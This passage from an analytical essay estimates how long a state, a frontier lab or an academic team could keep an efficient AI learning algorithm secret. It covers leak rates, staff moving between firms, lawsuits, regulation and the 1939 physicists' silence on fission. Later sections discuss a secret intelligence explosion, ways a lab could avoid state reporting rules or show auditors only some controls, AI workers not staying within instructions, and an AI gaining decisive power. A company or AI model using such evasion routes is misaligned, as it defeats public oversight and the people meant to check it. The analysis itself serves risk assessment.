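which is true whenever *p* is above one in nine. Verification could therefore be quite unreliable and still be good enough. But if a state thought it could race alone without anyone noticing, it might value that outcome at 9 instead of 2. It would then need to be more than 50% confident in the other side's restraint. At 10 or above, it would race whatever it expected the other side to do. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that much smaller training runs would make an agreement harder to enforce.

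Secrecy would reduce only the danger of war. The other two objections to racing also apply to a hidden project. The state may lose control of the system, and the few people who control it may gain the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. Secrecy may make this second danger worse, because courts and legislators can't restrain a project they don't know about.

### Theft in simulation games

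Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, competed to develop AI that would transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. Each turn covered about two years, and teams could keep their research secret.

Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games. A secret project's success often depended on whether another team managed to hack it, and teams that neglected security sometimes found out near the end that they had lost their lead. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader. The facilitators found that complete nationalization was easier for the Chinese team, while the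 American government usually had to settle for a partnership with companies.

This is weak evidence about real theft. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, sometimes by rolling dice, and co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so, and most came from Europe or North America. The rules also gave every team a score for "cyber power", which made theft an obvious option.

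The games also didn't test a cheap, hidden algorithm. Progress followed a fixed list of technologies and depended on a team's combined stock of researchers, data and computing power, while small start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. The results suggest that people who take advanced AI seriously soon think of stealing it, but they provide very little evidence about how often a real spy agency would succeed.

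### How long a state could rely on its lead

A state that made the discovery in its own classified laboratory could plausibly keep it secret for two or three years if only about ten people knew the method and no rumour got out. With a leak rate of 0.1 a year and a rediscovery rate of 0.2, the rate model gives a median of 2.3 years. A state that took over the discovery from a frontier lab would probably have less than a year, because more people would know and the lab's competitors would already be searching. With a total rate of 1.0 a year, the median is about eight months.

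Suppose isolation stretches the building time from 12 to 15 months, and the strongest rival still needs four months to catch up. If gaining a lasting intelligence advantage takes three more months, the secret has to last 14 months (15 plus 3, minus the rival's 4). The state with its own discovery has a 70% chance of keeping it that long, compared with 31% for the state that took one over. If the goal is military domination, and turning the lead into domination takes three years, the chances fall to 31% and 2%. Even these figures generously assume that the plan could overcome other countries' nuclear weapons.

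A state is therefore well placed to use a secret algorithm to improve its intelligence, but it should not count on domination. Its chances are best if the discovery is made in a small government programme that nobody is watching, which is currently unlikely.

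## If a frontier lab makes the discovery

A frontier lab could probably build the system faster than almost anyone else. It already has the chips and the money, and if Byrnes's upper estimate of 30 person-years is right, 60 of its engineers could finish in six months, provided the work divided well. It also has customers, so it could quickly start earning money from the system. But its closest competitors are just as well equipped and would soon catch up once they had the idea. The lab's lead would therefore depend heavily on secrecy, which is hard to maintain in a company whose staff often move to competitors and whose investors and customers want to know what it can do.

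### People who change employers

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring two for each one who left. Of those who had left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. An investor's report summarized by Fortune (2025) found that OpenAI had kept 67% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic.

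The AlphaFold 2 team gives a rough idea of how long people stay after a major discovery. Thirteen of the 29 named authors had left DeepMind by August 2026, five years after the paper came out, or about 12% a year. If 50 people at a lab knew the secret and left at that rate, six would go in the first year. Three or four of those would join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI if they chose new employers as the people who left DeepMind did. The 1% yearly leak rate per person in the earlier examples would then be right if one in seven of those who joined these rivals passed the idea on. If one in four did, the rate would be 1.8% per person, or 0.9 leaks a year for the whole group.

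People who knew the secret behind an unpublished breakthrough would have more reason to stay than the AlphaFold authors, most of whom DeepMind had moved to other work. The lab could also pay them enormous sums. But departures tend to come in groups, so a lab could go a year without losing anyone who knew the secret and then lose four in a month. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers followed him. When the start-up Thinking Machines lost its technology chief to OpenAI in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more researchers were leaving the same week.

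A researcher who changes jobs can also give the idea away without saying anything confidential. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), top researchers are valuable partly for their judgement about which ideas to pursue. If the breakthrough came from a neglected line of research, knowing that it was worth revisiting would be a large part of the secret. A new employer might learn this from what the researcher asked to work on.

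Buck estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, even though companies restrict some information internally. He often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another. Insiders also know what has failed. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up one kind of reinforcement learning would not bring massive gains. A rival who heard that could stop spending money on it and try a less popular approach, which might be the one the discoverer was hiding.

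### What the courts can stop

California, where many frontier labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Since 2024 this has included agreements signed in other states. Companies there rely on trade-secret law instead. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* reports that plaintiffs filed a record 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025.

One of them shows how little protection a company has if someone describes its methods in a job interview. Xuechen Li was one of about 20 early engineers on xAI's Grok model. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) reports xAI's claim that he copied confidential documents before resigning to join OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says he never worked there. xAI separately sued OpenAI, alleging that Li had revealed training techniques for Grok 4 in a recruiting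 presentation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for good in June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work. She also held that passively receiving a secret was not enough to make OpenAI liable. A discoverer would have a stronger case if it found out, and could prove, that a rival had knowingly used the idea.

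Apple has more evidence in its own case against OpenAI, filed the following month. It alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of files after joining OpenAI, and that OpenAI asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has countersued. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI agreed in October not to use the disputed secrets. A compact idea in somebody's memory doesn't leave the kind of evidence that laptops, downloads and physical parts do. In 2020, Apple won a case in which the court ruled that a company could not sue over a former employee's use of his own knowledge in a new job.

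Criminal law is slow even when the evidence is good. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking thousands of pages about the company's AI infrastructure. In August, a judge overturned the seven economic espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions needed no such proof, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In September, Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He had founded a Chinese AI company in 2023, and in the three years between then and his sentencing, a rival could have built an efficient learning algorithm many times over.

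Suing would also attract attention. To win in court, xAI had to say publicly that its secrets concerned reinforcement learning and the later stages of training. A lab with a real breakthrough might choose not to sue a suspected thief, to avoid telling every competitor where to look.

### Selling or hiding

A lab that sells the new system gets revenue and users, but it also shows every competitor what the system can do. AI Frontiers argues that labs have a growing incentive to keep their best models internal, because selling a system that speeds up AI research speeds up competitors' research too. In its example, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on problems from a leading mathematics competition in 2025, and the company did not plan to release it for months. But OpenAI announced the result, so its rivals knew about the capability long before they could buy the model. A lab that wants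 to hide a breakthrough would also have to give up this kind of publicity.

Working in secret is expensive with today's methods because someone has to pay for the data centres. A project built on an efficient algorithm would cost far less. A thousand chips at $2 an hour would cost about $18 million a year, and 60 researchers paid $2 million a year each would cost another $120 million. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round for his new company, Ineffable Intelligence. That would fund such a project for about eight years.

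Investors have shown they will wait for products. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion in April 2025 without having released anything. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before its first product. Both have since lost co-founders to larger companies, so having patient investors doesn't ensure that a lab keeps its people.

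Some of this money may also speed up independent rediscovery. Rzeczpospolita's *Wielka ucieczka z Big Tech. Start-upy przejmują najlepsze mózgi AI* describes investors backing alternatives to LLMs, including $1 billion for AMI Labs. Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, wants to build systems there that keep learning from the physical world. If this kind of research can lead to the algorithm, the discoverer should expect competition from well-funded groups.

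A frontier lab can avoid much of the choice between selling and hiding by continuing to sell its language models while only its own researchers use the new system. If the system found ways to improve those models, the better product would look like ordinary progress to competitors. Selling finished products such as coding agents would also help keep the discovery secret because, as Buck notes, they reveal less about the underlying model than direct access does.

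The lab's investors would be harder to satisfy. Axios reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares. A company preparing to list would have to decide what to tell buyers about a method that might make its data centres much less important. Telling only the largest investors would be safer than a public statement, but some of them may also own shares in a competitor.

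### An intelligence explosion in secret

The most extreme case would be a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI systems take over most of its research and build better and better successors while the public sees only older models. A company might keep this secret because an announcement could make competitors speed up, attract spies, or lead its own government to stop or take over the project.

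If AI systems did most of the research, far fewer people would have to know about the discovery than the hundreds of employees usually cited as the obstacle to secrecy. A few senior people could direct thousands of these systems, and the company can record everything the systems write and erase their memory of a task afterwards. It could move the remaining staff to other projects instead of dismissing them, so that outsiders wouldn't notice a sudden wave of departures.

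Several other objections apply mainly to ordinary AI. Satellites can spot large data centres, but not ten chips in an existing building. A company that needs little computing power doesn't have to keep raising billions from investors, and a system that learns from little data has less need for millions of users. Sceptics also expect gradual progress and strong competition to keep any company from getting far enough ahead for its secret to matter. That is a good reason to doubt a secret intelligence explosion based on LLMs. Byrnes's kind of breakthrough, if it is possible at all, would be an exception, because he expects the method to go from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years or less.

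Foreign spies would remain a problem. According to AI Frontiers, Google said its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights, far below what is needed to stop a leading intelligence service. AI workers can also cause leaks if they have internet access and don't reliably stay within their instructions.

An employee who warned the public that an intelligence explosion had started might not be believed, because people in AI have made so many exaggerated claims. Logs or samples of the system's work would be more convincing, but an employee who took them could face the same kind of lawsuit as Li. The threat of exposure may therefore restrain a company less than it seems to, especially if the explosion is over in a few months.

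Governments do at least know where the frontier labs are. If only a handful of companies could plausibly start an intelligence explosion, officials could concentrate on those.

### What the lab's extra chips would be worth

In Pilz and colleagues' model of how AI capabilities spread, the biggest spenders reach each new capability first, and others follow as it gets cheaper. By then the biggest spenders usually have something better, so they keep their lead even as access widens.

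The basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at once. Pilz and colleagues relax this assumption because frontier labs increasingly keep their advances to themselves, and they write that such improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. They also note that a leader's advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times as much computing power could improve on them very little.

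If the algorithm ran on one graphics card, anyone who knew the idea could afford to use it from the first day, so a large budget would no longer determine who gets the ability first. A frontier lab might still make the discovery first because it can run more experiments, but a small group with the right idea could make it first instead.

The biggest spender would probably still gain the most. If extra chips made each system smarter, a frontier lab would soon be far ahead of anyone with a single graphics card. If they didn't, perhaps because the system had to learn things in order as a child does, the lab could still run more copies. A data centre with 100,000 H100s does about as much arithmetic as 1.2 million RTX 4090s. If one RTX 4090 can run a human-level mind, as Byrnes assumes, the data centre could run more than a million workers, while a start-up that stole the idea and owned a thousand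 of the cards could run a thousand.

A leak to a small company might therefore do little damage at first, since the company couldn't match the lab's output. A leak to another frontier lab would be much worse, because that lab could deploy a million workers of its own. If people who know the secret change jobs, they are most likely to go to another frontier lab.

Pilz and colleagues add that a small performance advantage can be very valuable when rivals compete for a fixed prize, as in financial trading. A lab with a slight lead might earn a lot from trading without selling the system to anyone.

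### Which rules would reveal it

Most current rules apply to models that a company releases or trains with a lot of computing power, so a secret model trained with little could escape them.

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering it. Buck notes that the law requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks of models they use internally. This requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would include the leading labs. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten H100s running for two weeks, as Byrnes imagines, would perform about 10^22, a ten-thousandth of the limit. One RTX 4090 would take about 38,000 years to reach the limit. The law would therefore exempt a model trained this way even if a leading lab built it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January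 2027, takes a similar approach.

The lab could still cross the reporting limit of 10^26 operations in its own data centre. Training a larger version on 100,000 H100s at full speed would take it past the limit in about 12 days. If it built the new method on top of an existing language model, as Greenblatt expects, it would probably also have to count the computation used to train that model. To avoid reporting, the lab would have to use its best method only in small training runs, which might be a considerable sacrifice. Even then, officials could learn from a risk report what the system can do without learning how it works.

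The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, but only if it knows about the model. Since the Act mainly regulates what companies put on the European market, a lab that used the model only for its own research could argue that the Act's duties didn't apply.

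The US federal government relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release. A lab that never released its model would have nothing to submit. Outsiders can't easily check whether the government's review framework contains other provisions, because it was still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the government to release it.

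The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 has wider coverage. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits each company to monitoring its models "during training and deployment", with no exemption for small models. An internal team and an outside auditor check whether the controls work, and both report to a committee of the board. If a lab followed this honestly, at least one outsider should learn that a powerful new system existed. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and that the government doesn't appoint the auditor. A company could hide the new system by showing the auditor only the controls for its other models.

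Outside evaluators who work inside the lab would be harder to deceive. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedding such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. They might notice that several of the best researchers had stopped attending meetings, or that a small computing cluster was running something nobody would explain. Whether they found the project would depend on their right to enter every part of the company and ask about work that didn't look like a frontier model. They would only need to know what the system could do, so the lab could give them this access without telling many more people how it worked.

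### How long a lab could rely on its lead

Suppose the lab needs six months to build the system, and another frontier lab needs four once it has the idea. If conversion takes three months, perhaps by signing major customers to long contracts, the lab would need to keep the secret for five months. If conversion takes a year, it would need to keep the secret for 14 months. The next table uses the leak rate of 1.8% per person and the earlier, invented rediscovery rate of 0.2 a year. Putting the system on sale adds 1.4 a year, as before. In the last row, AI researchers at rival labs raise the rediscovery rate to 1.0 a year.

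| How the lab proceeds | Chance of 5 months | Chance of 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people know, nothing on sale | 63% | 28% |
| 50 people know, on sale from month 6 | 63% | 11% |
| 10 people know, AI systems do the rest | 85% | 64% |
| 10 people know, but rivals have equally good AI systems | 61% | 25% |

Replacing people with AI systems helps a great deal in keeping the discovery secret if no other lab can do the same. If other labs can, they also rediscover it faster, which cancels the benefit of fewer leaks. Because the frontier labs have so far stayed within months of each other, the last row is probably more realistic than the one above it.

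A frontier lab should therefore expect its secret to last about seven or eight months, and probably less than a year. If the secret lasted seven and a half months, the lab would have a working system five to six months before a rival did. It could use that time to run safety tests or win customers. To gain power that other labs and governments couldn't undo, it would have to turn its lead into that power extremely quickly, because its strongest competitors could use the same idea on just as many chips once they had it.

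## If a small academic team makes the discovery

Five university researchers could keep an algorithm secret more easily than a company with thousands of employees, because few people would know about it and probably nobody would be spying on the team. But academic careers depend on publishing, university computers are easy to break into, and the team would have no obvious way to turn a powerful system into money or influence.

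The team would also build the system slowly. Suppose each member has a 5% chance a year of giving the method away, five times the earlier invented figure, because academics discuss unfinished work with colleagues and visitors. Adding 0.2 a year for independent rediscovery makes the total rate 0.45 a year, so the median time before the secret gets out is about 18 months. The next table shows the team's chances against a frontier lab that needs four months to build the system once it has the idea.

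| Work required | Building time for five people | Chance of finishing before the lab | Chance of also completing a one-year conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 person-years | 1 year | 74% | 47% |
| 10 person-years | 2 years | 47% | 30% |
| 30 person-years | 6 years | 8% | 5% |

These figures are for a team that keeps quiet from the first day. A real team would probably have put much of the method online before having any reason to hide it.

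### Public but ignored

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the idea to be obscure rather than secret, meaning that rivals could read it but don't bother. He compares the future algorithm to probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertain quantities. Probabilistic programming beats a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, but most people in AI ignore it. Byrnes thinks the algorithms that lead to superintelligence will look about as marginal shortly before they succeed.

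Even a public claim to be close might not attract much attention. In Shapira's interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes recalls hearing the inventor Jeff Hawkins say on a podcast around 2019 that he was well on his way to understanding the cortex's learning algorithm and would build AGI. Shapira had come across Hawkins's ideas in 2006, found them exciting and gone back to programming. Byrnes doubts that Hawkins is about to succeed, but someone who really was close could say the same thing and get the same reaction.

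The importance of a published discovery can go unnoticed without anyone keeping it secret, even if hundreds of people have read the paper. But a leak usually gives a secret to one rival, while an impressive demonstration would alert all the labs at once, and they could download the paper and code in minutes.

The team also gains nothing from obscurity until it understands what it has. Its usable head start is roughly

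**date a capable rival sees what the method can do − date the team sees it**

A small team may publish an important discovery without recognizing its implications. In June 1940 the physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their observation that uranium turns into a new element, neptunium, when neutrons strike it. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, writes that they hadn't seen the connection with nuclear fission. Weeks earlier, Louis Turner at Princeton had worked out that the same process should go on to produce a fissionable element, which physicists later named plutonium. He had agreed to withhold his paper. Scientists as far away as Britain protested when McMillan and Abelson's letter appeared.

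A frontier lab might be the first to recognize what an academic team's toy model would do with a thousand times more computing power. Labs can also have AI systems read new papers and rerun the code on larger problems. LLMs would be useful for this even if they never become more than the research tools Byrnes expects.

### How long machine learning has ignored good ideas

Convolutional networks recognize images by sliding small pattern detectors across them. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten digits. Most computer vision researchers adopted the approach only after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition. Their network, AlexNet, had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. They trained it in about six days on two gaming graphics cards, so a small academic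 team with cheap hardware has already changed the direction of AI once.

| Idea | Published | Turning point | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained in the modern way | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years |
| Long short-term memory, a network that retains information over long sequences | 1997 | Google's voice search, 2015 | 18 years |
| Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise | 2015 | Images as good as those of the best rival methods, 2020 | 5 years |
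| The transformer | 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, 2018 | 1 year |

The choice of turning points is debatable, and four famous successes are a biased sample. Such a table can't include an idea that everyone still ignores.

The 23 years also overstate how long anyone could have exploited the neglect, because in 1989 nobody had the chips or the millions of labelled pictures. Nvidia made its gaming cards easy to program for other purposes in 2007, and the ImageNet collection appeared in 2009. A group that believed in the method then had about three years before most of the field adopted it. Others did believe in it. A Swiss group, for example, won smaller image competitions in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on gaming cards. Diffusion models needed further ideas before they worked well, so part of their five years was spent developing those ideas.

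If Byrnes is right that existing chips are good enough, three to five years is a better guess than twenty for how long an efficient algorithm could go unnoticed in a published paper. After AlexNet won, the neglect of its approach ended quickly, and most of the leading entries in the next year's competition used it.

### The physicists' silence on fission

In 1939 a few physicists tried to withhold research despite strong academic reasons to publish it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject, but Enrico Fermi dismissed the idea.

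Szilard nevertheless came close to succeeding. By early April, according to Weart, Fermi's group at Columbia University had delayed its own papers, another American laboratory had promised to cooperate, and leading British physicists supported the plan. Under the plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay publication. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

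Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and its refusal alone was enough to defeat the plan. The group had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and it doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement. Its members feared losing credit and research money to competitors. They had also seen a news report that wrongly suggested the Americans had published first. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments.

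Withholding individual results worked better. In early 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but agreed when a senior colleague asked. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but could never get enough of it. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. An academic team that had already published an early version of its algorithm could still slow rivals down by withholding the one step that makes it work well.

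In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful. It was still nominally in force in June 1945. But it began while Germany was defeating France. Nearly every important American physics paper also passed through one editor's office, whereas an AI researcher can put a paper and its code online without asking anyone.

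Breit also told authors he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates. The discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, according to a book review in Inference, but the details stayed out of print until after the war. An AI team could now get the same protection by posting a cryptographic fingerprint of its paper, which would reveal nothing about the idea but could later prove when the team had it.

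When researchers stop publishing, others can tell that something is happening. TIME observed that the *Physical Review* had so little new research it could print that it was appearing monthly instead of twice a month. Five academics who stopped publishing would attract much less notice, unless a rival was already following their work.

### Companies looking for the same thing

One such rival is Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025 that wants to train AI with much less data and computing power. It raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it raised another $1 billion in October with no product on sale. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*,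 the company estimates that people learn with 100,000 to a million times less data than current models, and it may give up gradient descent, the procedure that nearly all neural networks use to adjust their parameters.

| Organization | What it wants to build | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | AI that needs far less data and computing power | $180 million, then $1 billion |
| Core Automation | Models that need 100 times less data and keep learning | Seeking $500 million to $1 billion |
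| Flourish | Brain-inspired AI that uses less energy | Reportedly raising about $500 million |

These companies talk openly about their goals, partly because they need investors and staff, but they are less open about their methods. Flapping Airplanes plans to eventually sell its technology to other companies, so it has little reason to publish the part that works. Safe Superintelligence is more secretive. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that it had about 20 employees, discouraged them from naming the company on LinkedIn and had job candidates leave their phones in a shielded container. The Astera Institute, where Byrnes works, does share ideas in this area, including in *Part 1*, a free essay on how a brain could build its picture of the world from persistent objects.

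All this makes obscurity less reliable than it was for convolutional networks. If these companies doubled the rediscovery rate from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, the team would have a 34% chance of finishing ten person-years of work before the frontier lab, down from 47%. These companies' staff are also the people most likely to read an odd paper about learning from little data and take it seriously.

### What the team could do next

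Once the team understands its result, it has five main choices.

| Choice | Who learns the method | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everyone | It ends, and the labs with the most chips gain most |
| Found a company | New staff and perhaps some investors | Building gets faster, but leaks become more likely |
| Sell to a frontier lab | The buyer, and perhaps other bidders | The buyer takes it over |
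| Tell a government | Officials and their advisers | It depends on how quickly they act |
| Stay silent | Nobody new | It may last longest, but the work stays slow |

The AlexNet team published, founded a company and sold it within months. Google bought it for $44 million in an auction that also drew bids from Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. The method was already public, so the bidders were competing for three people who knew how to use it. A team that publishes can still make money, but it loses control over who builds the system.

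Selling a secret method is harder. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and once they've seen it, they have it for free. The team could let a lab test the system without explaining how it works. But the test would show the lab that the breakthrough exists and what it can do, and if the sale fell through, the lab could start its own search.

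Founding a company would probably give the team the best chance of finishing first. If the team spent six months raising money and hiring, 30 people could then do ten person-years of work in about four months. To finish before the frontier lab, they would have to keep the secret for six months, compared with 20 for the original five people. Even if talking to investors doubled the total risk of losing the secret to 0.9 a year, the chance of finishing first would be 64%, up from 47% without the company.

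Investors are a particular danger to secrecy, though, because they can casually mention that a small team has done something astonishing without understanding the algorithm. Flapping Airplanes shows how easily academics can now raise money. GV's *Better Wings* describes one founder's work as a Stanford PhD student, and notes that some of Flapping Airplanes' backers have invested in the established AI labs. GV itself belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind.

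A government could protect the team from spies and provide chips, but it might respond slowly. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that in March 1939 Fermi met US Navy representatives, who asked him to keep them informed. The first $6,000 arrived in February 1940, and the government decided to expand the work substantially only in December 1941, almost three years after the meeting. Officials take AI much more seriously today, but they also hear from many people who claim to have invented AGI. The team would probably need a demonstration to convince them, and would then lose much of its control over what happened.

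Secrecy is hardest on the team's youngest members. Szilard told the government's uranium committee that not publishing would be a sacrifice for physicists who hadn't yet made a name, and he suggested a fund to supplement their salaries. A doctoral student with a secret breakthrough and no papers would have the same problem. Members who disagree with the secrecy also have to go along with it. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept a majority vote. If one of five researchers shared his belief and refused to accept the vote, the secret would get out.

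### If the system does the rest

A small team has its best chance of gaining decisive power if the system itself does most of the work of developing the discovery and turning it into power. In Byrnes's fastest case, a system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within about a week, in a single training run. The team's lack of staff and money would then matter much less, because the system could earn money and find more hardware.

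Growing from ten chips to 100,000 takes a little over 13 doublings. A system that doubled its hardware every two weeks would need about six months, and one that doubled it every week would need three. Christiano objects that the rest of the world does far more research than any small group, and that would remain true until late in this growth. The team would also have to let the system act freely, since five people couldn't approve thousands of deals a day.

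Greenblatt's comments on *Foom & Doom 1* suggest that the first step may cost more than Byrnes expects. Greenblatt estimates from the Go program AlphaGo Zero that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. At $2 per chip-hour, Byrnes's two-week run on ten H100s costs about $7,000. Thirty times as much computation would cost about $200,000, which a research grant might cover, but 300 times as much would cost about $2 million. That is equivalent to running 3,000 chips for two weeks, and the team would probably have to explain to someone why it needed them.

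Other people's AIs might also have become powerful by then, but Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could still outbid or defeat them. He argues that adding intermediate stages wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be enormous. Greenblatt expects progress to be too smooth for a step that large.

If Byrnes is right, the decisive strategic advantage may belong to the AI rather than the team. The AI might hand that power to a person or an institution, or use it once to make the world safer and then delete itself. In each case, the outcome depends on the AI's goals or on whether its developers can still control it.

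Testing would give them only limited reassurance, because a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out a week later. Today's coding agents are obedient, which is some evidence that developers can make capable AI do as they ask. When Liron Shapira raised this in their 2026 interview, Byrnes said he expects the next kind of AI to have a quite different disposition, since it would rely on reinforcement learning and planning instead of imitation. He put his probability of doom at 90%, with many caveats. Humans show that such a system can care about others, but Byrnes said in the earlier interview with Shapira that he didn't yet have a viable plan for building one that does.

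Frontier labs and governments would face the same problem, but they could assign hundreds of people to it. Five academics who had expected another toy model might not even have disconnected their computer from the internet.

### What the team could expect

An academic team that recognized its discovery early and kept quiet could plausibly have the method to itself for a year or two. If the remaining work took only a few person-years, the team would have a good chance of building the system first, with some months left to test it and warn others. If the work took 30 person-years, the team would almost certainly need help from a company, a lab or a government to finish in time, and would have to share control of the result.

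The team probably wouldn't gain lasting power. To do so, it would need a system that was quick to build, could acquire resources within months and stayed under the control of a handful of people. The first two are possible if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, but he considers the third very unlikely with present knowledge. A more ordinary outcome is that the team publishes the method before anyone, including its own members, realizes what it can do, and so never has a usable lead.
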